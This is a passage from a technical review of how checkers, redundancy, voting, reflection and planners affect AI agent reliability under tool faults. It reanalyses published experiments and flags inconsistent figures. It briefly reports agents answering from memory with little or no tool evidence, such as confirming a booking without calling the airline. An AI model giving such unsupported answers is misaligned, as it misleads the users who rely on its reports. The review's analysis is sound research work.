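Suppose a worker gets the right answer 90% of the time. A checker rejects 70% of the worker's wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. The worker redoes each rejected answer once, again with a 90% chance of being right, and the redo is not checked.

| First answer | Checker | Share of runs | Share that ends right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | approves | 85.5% | 85.5% |
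| Right | rejects | 4.5% | 4.05% |
| Wrong | rejects | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Wrong | approves | 3.0% | 0% |

Adding the checker raises the success rate from 90% to about 95.9% if the checker's own call never fails. If that call fails 10% of the time and the harness then aborts the run, success drops to $0.9 \times 95.85\%$, or about 86.3%, which is worse than having no checker. If the harness instead continues with the unchecked answer, success is about 95.3%. The harness's error handling accounts for this nine-point difference, since the checker judges answers equally well in both cases.

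An aborting checker neither raises nor lowers the success rate when its call fails about 6% of the time. Yang cites a 2026 Datadog survey in which 5% of logged model calls returned errors. At that rate, an aborting checker would bring success to 91.1%, so it would barely be worth having.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives the general condition for a checker whose calls always go through. It helps if

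$$(1-p)\,c\,r > p\,f\,b,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the worker is right, $c$ the share of errors caught, $r$ the share of caught errors that get fixed, $f$ the false-alarm rate, and $b$ the chance that a false alarm ruins a correct answer. In the example above, the left side is 0.063 and the right side 0.0045. False alarms do little damage there because the redo is usually right too.

Real checkers can be much weaker than this one. In a company's test of its own product, a spreadsheet agent, Dastidar measured a catch rate of about 20% and a fix rate of about 75%. With a worker that is right 90% of the time, a checker with those rates would add 1.5 percentage points, and it would do more harm than good if its own failures aborted more than about 1.6% of runs. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a checker on retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes (61%) and 16 of 92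 correct ones (17%). With those rates, the system in the example would be right about 94% of the time.

The most important assumption is that the redo is as good as a fresh attempt. Suppose the worker always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The redo then repeats every error the checker caught, and success stays at 90% however good the checker is. Real workers fall somewhere between these two cases, and the only way to find out where is to run the same tasks repeatedly.

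Allowing more redos doesn't help much either. Suppose the worker keeps trying until the checker approves. The checker approves 88.5% of answers, including wrong answers that make up 3% of the total. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) divides the second figure by the first to get the final error rate, here 3.4%, so success is at most 96.6%, after an average of 1.13 attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for checkers that sometimes approve wrong answers, and notes that asking a checker about the same answer again doesn't give an independent opinion. A small improvement per step still matters on long tasks. Ten steps all succeed in 35% of runs if each step succeeds 90% of the time, and in about 71% if each succeeds 96.6% of the time.

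False rejections also tend to cluster. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checkers that language models write as code, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every answer to their task. A 5% false-rejection rate could therefore mean that 5% of tasks have a checker that rejects every answer. An agent that needs the checker's approval to finish would never complete those tasks.

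Misses can coincide with the worker's errors as well. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, writes the chance that a wrong action gets past a checker as

$$pq' + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q'(1-q')},$$

where $p$ is now the worker's error rate, $q'$ the checker's miss rate and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. If both rates are 10%, independent failures let 1% of wrong actions through. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to 3.7%. Bob's truncated flight list, which misleads the loop and the checker alike, is an extreme case.

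### Second paths and shared faults

Added components help reliability most when they are redundant. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the textbook formulas to agents, multiplying the parts' success rates if every part has to work and their failure rates if one working part is enough. Two message paths that each deliver 81% of messages together deliver $1 - 0.19^2$, or 96.4%, if they fail independently.

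Suppose instead that a fault in a shared service blocks both paths 10% of the time, and that each path also has its own 10% fault. Each path still delivers $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$, so testing the paths separately would not reveal the shared fault. Together they deliver $0.9 \times (1 - 0.1^2)$, or 89.1%. More paths cannot raise delivery above 90%, because the shared fault blocks them all. Timing can also limit the benefit of redundancy. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a second path helped a lot overall but hardly at all when the fault occurred before that path had the evidence.

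Majority voting adds a voter, which can itself fail. If three independent agents are each wrong 10% of the time, at least two are wrong in 2.8% of cases. A voter that fails in 5% of cases raises the total failure rate to 7.7%, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 5%.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied this reasoning to three models that read hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages. The best model made no errors in 90 runs, the middle one made 7 in 87 and the weakest made 30 in 90. The majority vote was wrong once in 90 runs, so voting protected the system against the weakest model, but there was no sign that it beat the best one. From the models' separate results, Tunctürk and colleagues estimated that the vote would fail 3.5% to 6.1% of the time with a perfect voter and 8.3% to 10.8% with a voter that fails 5%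 of the time. The middle model's failure rate on its own was 8.2% to 12.6%, so the voter's failures would cancel most of the benefit. Nine chemicals is a very small sample, and the repeated runs only show how consistent each model is on them.

Language models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one Claude model interpreted a teammate in the card game Hanabi, and all three were wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. By the usual formula, $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21)$, ten such judges provide about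 as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

### Several agents that must all succeed

Dividing a task among agents without any redundancy has the opposite effect. Banu's Theorem 4 considers $n$ agents with separate subtasks, each of which fails with probability $p$, where any failure spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the whole fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so

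$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \le n.$$

If three agents each fail independently 10% of the time, at least one fails in 27.1% of runs, 2.71 times as often as a single agent. If a central reviewer catches and removes a share $d$ of the errors, the limit on this ratio drops from $n$, the number of agents, to $n(1-d)$. With $d = 0.5$, the failure rate for three agents falls to 14.3%. This reduction is a best case because Banu's reviewer never breaks down or rejects correct work.

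The limit of $n$ needs no independence, since the union bound holds however the failures are related. If all three agents always fail on the same runs, the ratio is 1. (Banu notes that a published error-amplification figure of 17.2 is a different kind of ratio, so it doesn't test the theorem.)

The theorem compares a team doing $n$ subtasks with one agent doing a single subtask, so it is less relevant to the choice between one agent and several than it may seem. One agent that did all three subtasks, with the same 10% chance of error on each, would also fail in 27.1% of runs. Splitting the work raises the failure rate only if the handovers lose information or the separate agents are more error-prone than one agent would be.

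### Where the model breaks

The formula gives every call the same chance of making the run fail, which becomes less realistic as the context fills up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) lets the error rate grow with the length of the context. In its illustration, an agent reconciling a ledger has an error rate of about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. A fresh agent starts again with a short context, but each handover adds about a 2% chance of error. With these values, a single agent completes 20 transactions without error in about 57% of runs, while four agents handling five transactions each do so in about 71%, including handover errors. Adding agents can therefore reduce errors even without redundancy.

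Anchan and Sen also tested this on a real ledger task. They measured one agent's decline and the losses at handover, and predicted that splitting the work would raise the success rate beyond about ten steps. It did at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 points of the predictions. They tested only one task with one model, and nothing below 20 steps, so the crossover at about ten steps remains a prediction. A planner or memory that fills the context would have the opposite effect and raise the error rate of the agent's other calls.

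Assuming a fixed error rate also hides differences between tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, which gives the same exponential decline in success as the formula here. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across tasks of different lengths can't show whether this is true. If half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry a 20% risk, the average risk at the start is 10.5%. After ten steps, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks and the average is about 3%, although no task has become safer. Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk falls within a task or the average falls because runs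 on hard tasks fail sooner.

Finally, a fault can change what the agent does next. The agent might try another tool after a timeout, or save a false price in a note that three later steps rely on. The number of calls then depends on the faults, and a single fault can spoil several steps. Averages for $m$ and $u$ still describe such runs, but they may not hold at a different fault rate.

### What the model tells an experimenter to log

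Besides the number of faults per run, the model points to several other quantities that an experimenter should record for each architecture:

| Quantity | What to log |
|---|---|
| Clean success, $s_0$ | repeated runs of each task without stress |
| Exposure, $m$ and $q$ | tool and model calls per run, and every fault, including altered results |
| Recovery, $1-u$ | whether the agent got what it needed after each fault, and in how many extra calls |
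| Checker | errors caught and missed, correct answers rejected, success of redos |
| The component's own failures | how often its calls failed, and whether the run continued |
| Shared faults | how often two paths or agents failed on the same run |

For single faults, Wang and colleagues record the origin, how the error spread, what detected it, the response and the consequence. This record matters most for silent faults, which produce no error messages.

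Comparing logs from two fault rates would also test the model. An agent with five calls and $u = 0.2$ should keep about 93% of the successes it has without faults when 7.5% of calls have a fault, and 75% when 27.5% do, provided the types of fault stay the same. If it keeps far fewer at the higher rate, its faults are probably interacting, and a recovery rate measured when faults are rare would poorly predict recovery during an outage.

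## Experiments that add self-reflection to a single agent

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey of agent designs, says that reflection is especially important under tool failures such as timeouts and repeated retries, because an agent that works out what went wrong can correct its next call. Gupta compared a ReAct agent with a Reflexion agent under faults and rewordings and reached the opposite conclusion. If the survey is right, reflection should raise the recovery rate in the exposure model. In Gupta's data, the recovery rate was lower with reflection, and the agent also made more calls.

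### A gap of three runs

In the January 2026 preprint, Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each as a ReAct agent and as a Reflexion agent. The 20 tasks were split equally among scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each agent attempted every task twice with faults and twice without in each of three wordings (the original, a light rewording and a medium one), for 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested each type of fault separately, bringing the total to 1,280.

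The comparison of architectures uses far fewer runs than that, because only the Gemini results are broken down by architecture. Each agent made 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 runs for each wording, half of them with faults. Gupta reports percentages, and the counts below are derived from the design.

| Agent | Original wording | Medium rewording | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 97.5% (78 of 80) | 90.0% (72 of 80) | 7.5 |
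| Reflexion | 96.3% (77 of 80) | 86.3% (69 of 80) | 10.0 |

(The counts add up to the published totals for both agents together, 96.9% and 88.1%, so the recount is probably right.)

Reflexion succeeded in one fewer run than ReAct with the original wording and three fewer with medium rewordings. Two equally good agents would differ by at least three runs about half the time. The estimated loss of reliability from reflection under rewording is the growth in that gap, which is two runs, or 2.5 points. Its standard error is nearly 6 points.

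Gupta also reports a "surface volume" for each agent, 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion. Gupta defines it as an integral over fault and rewording intensities from 0 to 1, but the experiments test intensities only up to 0.2, so the published figures are presumably averages over the settings tested. If they are average success rates, the difference between the agents is six runs in 240.

A much larger study could detect a difference of this size. To have an 80% chance of telling 90.0% from 86.25% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need

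$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8625 \times 0.1375\,\right]}{(0.9-0.8625)^2} \approx 1{,}160$$

independent runs per agent, more than 14 times as many as Gupta had. With 80 runs each, Reflexion's success rate would have to drop to about 73% before the study had the same chance of detecting the difference. A reliability cost of 2.5 points is harder still, and would take about 3,400 runs in each of the four cells.

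Gupta paid 2.5 cents per hundred Gemini runs, so running each of the two agents 1,160 times would cost about 60 cents in total. Writing more tasks would be harder, but repeating the same 20 tasks 58 times would show only how the agents differ on those 20.

The gap looks widest in error recovery. The ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors (81%), while the Reflexion agent recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). After each error, ReAct made an average of 1.2 extra tool calls and Reflexion made 1.8. If the errors are independent, a gap this wide would appear about 13% of the time between two equally good agents. The data are consistent with Reflexion's recovery rate being anywhere from slightly higher than ReAct's to 30 points lower. That range is too narrow because the same tasks recur, so a task on which an agent handles errors badly counts several times.

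### Figures that don't reconcile

Gupta suggests that reflection amplifies faults, based on the claim that faults lower ReAct's success by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10.0. But in the table above, rewording causes exactly those drops.

This could be a coincidence, but the fault figures can't come from runs with the original wording. ReAct failed only twice in those 80 runs, so its fall would be at most 5 points, even if both failures came in the 40 runs with faults. Reflexion failed three times, so its fall would be at most 7.5. The medium rewordings alone can't produce the figures either. A 7.5-point fall between two sets of 40 runs means three more failures in one set than in the other, and ReAct's eight failures can't be split that way. An average over all three wordings could give 7.5 and 10.0, and so could a mix-up between the results for faults and the results for rewording.

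The separate test of fault types suggests that faults had a much smaller effect. The two agents together passed 77 of 80 runs with mixed faults (96.25%). If faults had lowered their pass rates by 7.5 and 10.0 points, they should have passed about 73, even starting from a perfect score. Chance could explain a difference of four runs. But if this test used the original wording, as its size suggests, its result matches the table in showing that faults alone barely hurt either agent, which left very little harm for reflection to amplify.

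The preprint doesn't report a valid success rate without faults for either agent. Gupta gives 96.88% as the baseline for both agents with the original wording and no faults, but that figure is the table's 155 successes in 160 runs, half of which had faults. The true baseline covers only 80 runs, and a 96.88% success rate would require 77.5 successes, which is impossible. Without separate rates for runs with and without faults, readers can't calculate how much reflection reduces reliability under faults.

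The results by domain have a similar problem. The ReAct agent reportedly passed 87.5% of its fault-free travel runs and the same share of its shopping runs. The stated design has five tasks per domain, each in three wordings with two attempts, which makes 30 runs. But 87.5% of 30 is 26.25, which isn't a whole number of runs. The percentage would fit four tasks per domain, with 21 of 24 runs passed.

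In mid-January 2026, the public record of Gupta's preprint listed one version, dated 3 January, and no code or data. The discrepancies remain unresolved without run logs or a corrected version.

### Exposure, misdiagnosis or chance

If the recovery figures are right and the difference between the agents is real, poorer recovery explains most of it. Reflexion failed to recover from 17 errors and ReAct from nine. If Reflexion had recovered at the same rate as ReAct, about ten of its 52 errors would have remained unrecovered. Encountering more errors therefore accounts for about one of Reflexion's eight additional unrecovered errors, and poorer recovery for the other seven.

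Reflexion's 67% recovery rate is oddly low, because it made nearly two extra calls per error, and in this benchmark one blind retry works 82.5% of the time and a second raises that to 97%. If the errors are independent, a rule that retried exactly once would have less than a 1% chance of doing that badly, which is stronger evidence than the comparison with ReAct. Reflexion probably used the extra calls for something other than repeating the failed call. However, Gupta doesn't define recovery. If it means that the whole task succeeded after the error, unrelated mistakes would also lower the rate.

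The model would produce this pattern if it misdiagnosed a network fault as its own mistake. For example, when the hold tool times out, Bob's agent might decide that AA-500 was the wrong flight and hold BA-200 instead. Gupta's account of failed runs doesn't separate the two architectures or describe any misdiagnosis.

Reflexion has misdiagnosed failures elsewhere. *MAR* (2025) describes a coding task in which a function named "double_the_difference" was supposed to add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After its first attempt failed, the agent inferred in its reflection that the function should double the difference between the elements. It rewrote the whole program to do that, and the result was further from the goal than the first attempt.

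Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, tested how well models diagnose failures in agent runs. They collected 1,821 recorded runs of agents in text games, simulated households and laboratories, shopping and travel planning. Two AI models annotated where each run went wrong and why, and a human expert settled disagreements about the main failures. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B then had to judge whether a run contained a failure, locate it and name its cause. Both correctly judged whether there was a failure in about 94% of runs, but they got all three answers right in fewer than 30%.

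Huang and colleagues also tested whether a correct reflection helps. They gave agents a recorded failure to learn from, then put them in a situation where they could make the same kind of mistake again. Agents avoided repeating mistakes confined to a single step 48.5% of the time after a fully correct reflection and 37.3% of the time otherwise.

Agents whose reflections located the failure correctly, whether or not they diagnosed the cause correctly, avoided repeating it 34.6% of the time, compared with 39.6% for the rest. Subtracting the fully correct reflections from the first group leaves agents that found the right step but misdiagnosed the cause, and these avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time. A confident wrong explanation may therefore be worse than a vague one, as Huang and colleagues suggest. However, this is a correlation across very different tasks, and the failures that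 are easy to locate may be hard to avoid.

Overall, Reflexion made little difference to task scores in this study. With Qwen3-32B, it scored higher than ReAct in two of the six environments and lower in the other four, but the gap was less than a point in three of those four. With GPT-4.1, it scored two to three points higher than ReAct in both environments tested.

All the failures that Huang and colleagues studied were the agents' own mistakes. Outside faults could be easier to diagnose than a bad search strategy, since a timeout message shows what went wrong. They could also be harder to diagnose if an agent reflects on its own conduct and never considers that the tool was broken. Iannillo and colleagues' planner seems to have made this mistake when it kept reformatting its requests to a broken tool.

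Chance could explain the difference in Gupta's success rates. If the recovery gap is real, misdiagnosis is a better explanation than exposure, but confirming that would require reading the traces of the 17 unrecovered errors.

### A second test with noisy tools

The study closest to a replication is *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model to recover from errors and compared it with several other methods, including Reflexion. The underlying model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They tested it on AgentNoiseBench, which disturbs either the tool results or the user's messages in two existing benchmarks, τ²-Bench and VitaBench. τ²-Bench is a successor to *τ-bench*, and VitaBench has longer tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. The table gives the success rates in per cent and the loss of reliability in points.

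| Benchmark | Condition | Qwen3-8B alone | With Reflexion | Reliability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | clean | 26.2 | 34.5 | – |
| τ²-Bench | noisy tools | 14.1 | 17.2 | +5.2 |
| τ²-Bench | noisy user | 26.2 | 29.3 | +5.2 |
| VitaBench | clean | 11.4 | 6.8 | – |
| VitaBench | noisy tools | 3.3 | 7.8 | −9.1 |
| VitaBench | noisy user | 5.5 | 0.2 | +0.7 |

On τ²-Bench, Reflexion lost more points to noisy tools than the model alone did, which fits Gupta's claim. It still solved more tasks than the model alone with noisy tools, because it started from a higher clean score. On VitaBench, it did worse than the model alone on clean runs and better with noisy tools. A developer who expected unreliable tools would have chosen Reflexion on both benchmarks, although noise hurt it more than it hurt the model alone on τ²-Bench and less on VitaBench.

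These results are no more conclusive than Gupta's. The 3-point advantage with noisy tools on τ²-Bench could easily be chance on a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. On VitaBench, success rates are so low that the model alone could not fall much further, and Reflexion's small rise from 6.8% to 7.8% when the tools became noisy is presumably luck. Researchers also tend to tune a rival method less carefully than their own. Still, the results are evidence against any general rule that reflection worsens the effect of tool faults.

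The result with noisy users is harder to dismiss. When users' messages became unreliable, Reflexion's success rate on VitaBench fell to 0.2%, while the model alone solved 5.5% of tasks. In Gupta's study, the gap between the two agents' success rates was also largest when requests were reworded. Reflection may be more vulnerable to a confusing user than to a failing tool, perhaps because a critique based on a misread request sends every later step in the wrong direction. Neither study tested this explanation.

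Dong and colleagues argue that reflection also fails on silent faults, because nothing in the model's context contradicts the failed plan and the critique tends to restate it. This is plausible, and Bob's truncated flight list is an example, but the evidence they cite is weak. They cite Reflexion doing worse than the model alone on VitaBench, but that was in the clean runs, where nobody had tampered with the tools.

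### Reflecting before each action

An agent can also reflect without waiting for a failure. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee et al., 2025) changes what a ReAct agent writes in its thoughts. A ReAct thought is usually about the next action, such as "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it." The ReflAct prompt instead has the model "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before it acts. In the same situation, the model writes that the agent is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle, and is therefore closer to putting it on the toilet. This makes the thoughts slightly longer but adds no tool or model calls.

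Kim and colleagues first measured how strongly thoughts influence an agent's choice of action in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text. They used the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's choice, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it settles on one. Average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct thoughts. Thoughts made the model far more decisive, whether they were right or wrong. In one task, an agent looking for a bar of soap returned a soap bottle to a cabinet and then planned to search the same cabinet again. It failed to account for what it had already seen and ended up in a loop.

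On the 134 ALFWorld tasks, ReflAct did better than plain ReAct with all four models:

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |

Kim and colleagues then compared which tasks each agent failed, using GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct failed some tasks that the agent without thoughts solved, so its reasoning introduced new failures. ReflAct was never the only agent to fail a task.

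It is encouraging that ReflAct was never the only agent to fail a task, but this result is easy to overstate. ReflAct may still have failed tasks that ReAct solved, as long as the agent without thoughts failed them too. Only tasks that both other agents solved could reveal a failure unique to ReflAct. With Llama-3.1-8B, the agent without thoughts solved just 29 of the 134 tasks, so at most 29 could have revealed one. The GPT-4o result is more informative because the other two agents solved at least 82 of the same tasks.

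In another experiment, Kim and colleagues gave each type of agent three further attempts, with Reflexion's critiques added. This usually raised success rates, but not for two Llama agents in a set of text adventure games. With GPT-4o, ReflAct's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 93.3% to 94.8%, a gain of two tasks. ReAct with Reflexion never matched the success rate of ReflAct's first attempt.

Kim and colleagues didn't inject any faults. Their closest example to a fault is an agent that tries to cool a lettuce with the fridge from across the room and gets the reply "Nothing happens." The ReflAct agent notes where it is standing, works out that it has to be at the fridge, walks over and succeeds. The mistake in this case was the agent's own. If the fridge had been broken, the reply might have been identical, and the same reflection would have led the agent to walk over for nothing. Tracking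 the current state should still help in an outage, since an agent that records which actions have failed is less likely to keep repeating them. Whether it does help when tools fail is an open question.

### What an error message tells the agent

Whether reflection succeeds can depend on what the tool returns. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) describes a pilot in which a recipe service rejected invalid requests with different kinds of error message. When a request put baking powder in a meringue, agents given a conventional error message fixed the recipe in six of nine runs. They fixed it in all nine when the message explained in a sentence that a meringue shouldn't contain baking powder, and in all nine when it gave a structured correction. Nine runs per message is very few, and a service that is down can't return a correction. Even with the structured correction, agents sometimes caused a new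 error by adding the suggested ingredient without removing the old one.

An agent may not need to reflect to recover from a simple timeout. *AgentCheck* replays a fault against an agent with and without a proposed remedy, and tests five agents on 120 scenarios. Plain retrying raised the weakest agent's success on timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%. With stale data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever remedy it had. Reflection would have to improve on plain retrying to justify its extra calls on timeouts. For reflection to help with stale data, the agent would need a reason to doubt the data.

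Small models seem to be poor at repairing failed calls, even when they have detected an error. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) introduced a test made up entirely of failed tool calls. Open models repaired at most 9.6% of them at the first try, and a prompt telling them to correct themselves helped only a little. Training on repairs helped more, raising Llama-3.1-8B's repair rate from 0.7% to 4.7% at the first try and from 6.8% to 26.4% within five. These rates are still low, though current frontier models are far more capable than any in this test.

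The model that Dong and colleagues trained with failing tools reached 62.1% on clean τ²-Bench tasks and 38.4% with noisy tools. This drop of 23.7 points is about twice that of the untrained Qwen3-8B, so by the measure used here, training made the model almost 12 points less reliable. But with noisy tools, the trained model solved nearly three times as many tasks as the untrained one. It writes no separate critiques when it runs, so its loop has no added reflection component.

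The training data included runs in which the model continued from the point of an error and runs in which it restarted the task. When Dong and colleagues left out the runs that continued, average success under noise on τ²-Bench fell from 45.9% to 41.3%. Leaving out the restarted runs instead lowered it to 42.4%. The difference is too small to rank the two kinds, but learning to repair a run in progress was at least as useful as learning to start over. Learning to repair matters for jobs like Bob's booking, where the agent can't reset the airline's system.

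## Experiments on planners, memory and recovery code

Iannillo and colleagues compared a planning agent with two plain loops under mostly permanent faults, and the planning agent lost at least as much of its score as either loop. Planning should help with such faults, because neither reflection nor retrying will get a result from a tool that has permanently failed, and the agent has to find another route.

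### A planner against two loops

Iannillo and colleagues tested three architectures on 25 tasks, using two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They ran each combination three times with faults, three times with an idle injector and three times with no injector. The 1,350 runs included 150 with faults for each architecture.

The planning agent comes from MCP-Bench, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. In each round, the model lists the tool calls to make and decides in the same response whether another round should follow. The harness runs the listed calls in parallel and gives the model the results, including any error messages, when it plans the next round. The other two agents use the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain, two libraries for building agents. Both agents are ReAct-style loops in which the model calls tools and reads results until it writes a message without a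 tool call.

| | LangChain | OpenAI SDK | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost beyond LangChain's loss | – | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Faults per run | 2.3 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| Tool calls per faulted run | 2.5 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| After a fault, calls the same tool again | 24% | 18% | 21% |
| After a fault, calls a different tool | 33% | 33% | 68% |
| After a fault, stops calling tools | 44% | 49% | 11% |

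(The planner's faults slightly outnumber its calls, presumably because the two averages come from different logs.)

Faults lowered the average task-completion score by nearly five points out of ten, far more than the choice of architecture did. In Iannillo and colleagues' statistical model, faults lowered LangChain's score by 4.26 points. The planner lost 0.93 points more than LangChain (p = 0.048), and the OpenAI SDK lost 0.84 more (p = 0.074). These extra losses are reductions in reliability, measured in points out of ten rather than success rates.

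Neither result is firm. The 95% interval for the planner's extra loss is 0.01 to 1.86 points, and the SDK's is −0.08 to 1.77. Correcting for two comparisons would double the p-values to about 0.10 and 0.15. Iannillo and colleagues call the effect suggestive.

Even if the differences are real, the planner may not be the cause. The OpenAI SDK agent has no planner and lost almost as much as the agent with one. If two versions of the same loop can differ by 0.84 points, a gap of 0.93 between a planner and a loop is weak evidence about the effect of planning. The three programs also differ in how they format tool calls, pass errors to the model and decide when to stop.

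Exposure to faults doesn't explain the ranking either. The planner encountered almost five times as many faults as the SDK agent, but its score fell by about the same amount. Every tool was usually broken from the start, so later broken calls did little further harm. Among completed runs with at least one fault, each additional fault was associated with a score 0.06 points higher, although the interval just includes zero. Agents that received subtly corrupted data tended to keep calling tools, which raised their fault counts, and they still produced partial answers.

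The planner's extra calls would matter more on a network with brief, independent faults. At Gupta's medium fault rate and 80% recovery, an agent that makes 8.3 calls would keep about 74% of its clean successes, and one that makes 1.9 calls would keep about 93%. To make up the difference, the planner would have to recover from faults much more often. Iannillo and colleagues saw too few brief faults to test whether it does.

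### What the agents did after a fault

The planner tried a different tool after 68% of faults, about twice as often as either loop. Iannillo and colleagues trace this to the code around the model. The planning prompt asks for a fresh list of tools in every round, so the easiest continuation is to list another tool. In the two loops, the model ends the run by writing an answer, and it often did so once it could not come up with another approach.

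Trying another tool almost never helped in this test, though it is sensible when one service is down. The planner's most useful habit therefore earned it no credit, and the time spent on it counted against the planner.

The planner also repeated failing calls more often. Iannillo and colleagues found 38 runs in which an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and 25 of them came from the planner. The longest streak, also by the planner, was 12 calls. The most expensive of these runs used 52 tool calls and about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for) on a task whose tools were broken.

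LangChain's apparent advantage may come partly from answers that didn't rely on tools, which tool faults can't damage. In 14 of its 150 faulted runs, it gave a plausible answer with little or no tool evidence, compared with nine runs for the SDK agent and four for the planner. LangChain did this equally often without faults, so the faults didn't cause it. If these answers scored four points above the average faulted run, they would raise LangChain's average by about 0.37 points and the planner's by 0.11. That difference would explain more than a quarter of the gap between their averages.

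Iannillo and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that gives no credit for such answers. On that score, faults lowered task fulfilment by 63% overall, compared with 58% on the ordinary score. An answer from memory may be correct for a unit conversion, but a confirmation of Bob's flight written without calling the airline would be worse than an error message.

### When another tool still works

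*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the situation that should suit a planner better. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. In 300 of the tasks, at least one step has a substitute, such as a second tool or a chain of tools that produces the same result. For Bob, the substitute might be another flight-search service.

ToolMaze injects a fault into whichever of the equivalent tools the agent calls first and leaves the others working. Agents can't avoid the fault by luck, and making extra calls doesn't expose them to more faults. ToolMaze therefore measures recovery while holding exposure to faults roughly constant, which neither Gupta nor Iannillo and colleagues did.

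An agent recovers if it retries after a brief fault, finds a substitute for a broken tool, or stops and reports the problem when no substitute exists. With a prompt that warned of possible failures, nine models recovered at these average rates:

| | Fault affects one call | Fault lasts for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Clear error message | 81% | 38% |
| Bad data without an error message | 28% | 18% |

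Agents were good at retrying a tool but much worse at working around it. A good replanner should raise the 38% rate. But Zhu and colleagues compared models and prompts, not architectures, so their results don't show that a separate planning component would supply the missing skill.

Agents did best on tasks that offered simple alternatives for a single step, and less well on straight chains with no alternatives. When the alternatives were themselves chains of several tools, or when several branches each had their own alternatives, performance fell again and agents wasted more calls. These harder tasks are also longer, averaging 11 steps in the most complex group compared with just over five in the simplest, so length may account for part of the decline.

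Recovery rates for bad data were low even though many of the faults were fairly obvious, including physically impossible values, irrelevant responses and records that contradicted themselves. The fault in Bob's shortened flight list would probably be harder to spot because the list looks normal.

The warning added the least overhead of any component in the study. It is a few lines of prompt saying that tools may fail, with instructions to check whether results make sense and to stop and report when no approach works. It adds no tool or model calls. The table gives success rates in per cent without and with the warning.

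| Model | Clean | Error, one call | Error, lasting | Bad data, one call | Bad data, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 22.8 → 25.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 7.3 → 9.0 |

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost matched its clean score on brief faults with error messages. A developer could reasonably try a one-paragraph warning before adding a planner to handle timeouts. But MiniMax-M2.7 gained much less, and no model came close to its clean score when faults lasted.

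Part of the gain may come from the warning prompt describing the scoring rule. In the 100 tasks without substitutes, the correct response to a lasting fault is to stop and report it, and the prompt explicitly asks for this. An agent given the warning might also reject good data on clean runs. Zhu and colleagues list a second set of clean scores beside the results with the warning, and these differ from the first by at most 3.5 points. However, they describe clean runs as using only the standard prompt, so the effect of false alarms is unclear.

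### Model size

A developer could also use a larger model instead of adding a component. Iannillo and colleagues conclude, in the title of their paper, that a larger model doesn't make an agent more tolerant of faults, but their data are too imprecise to support a general rule. Under faults, the 120B and 20B models kept almost the same share of their clean scores, but the 95% interval for the difference extends from 39 percentage points worse to 37 points better for the larger model.

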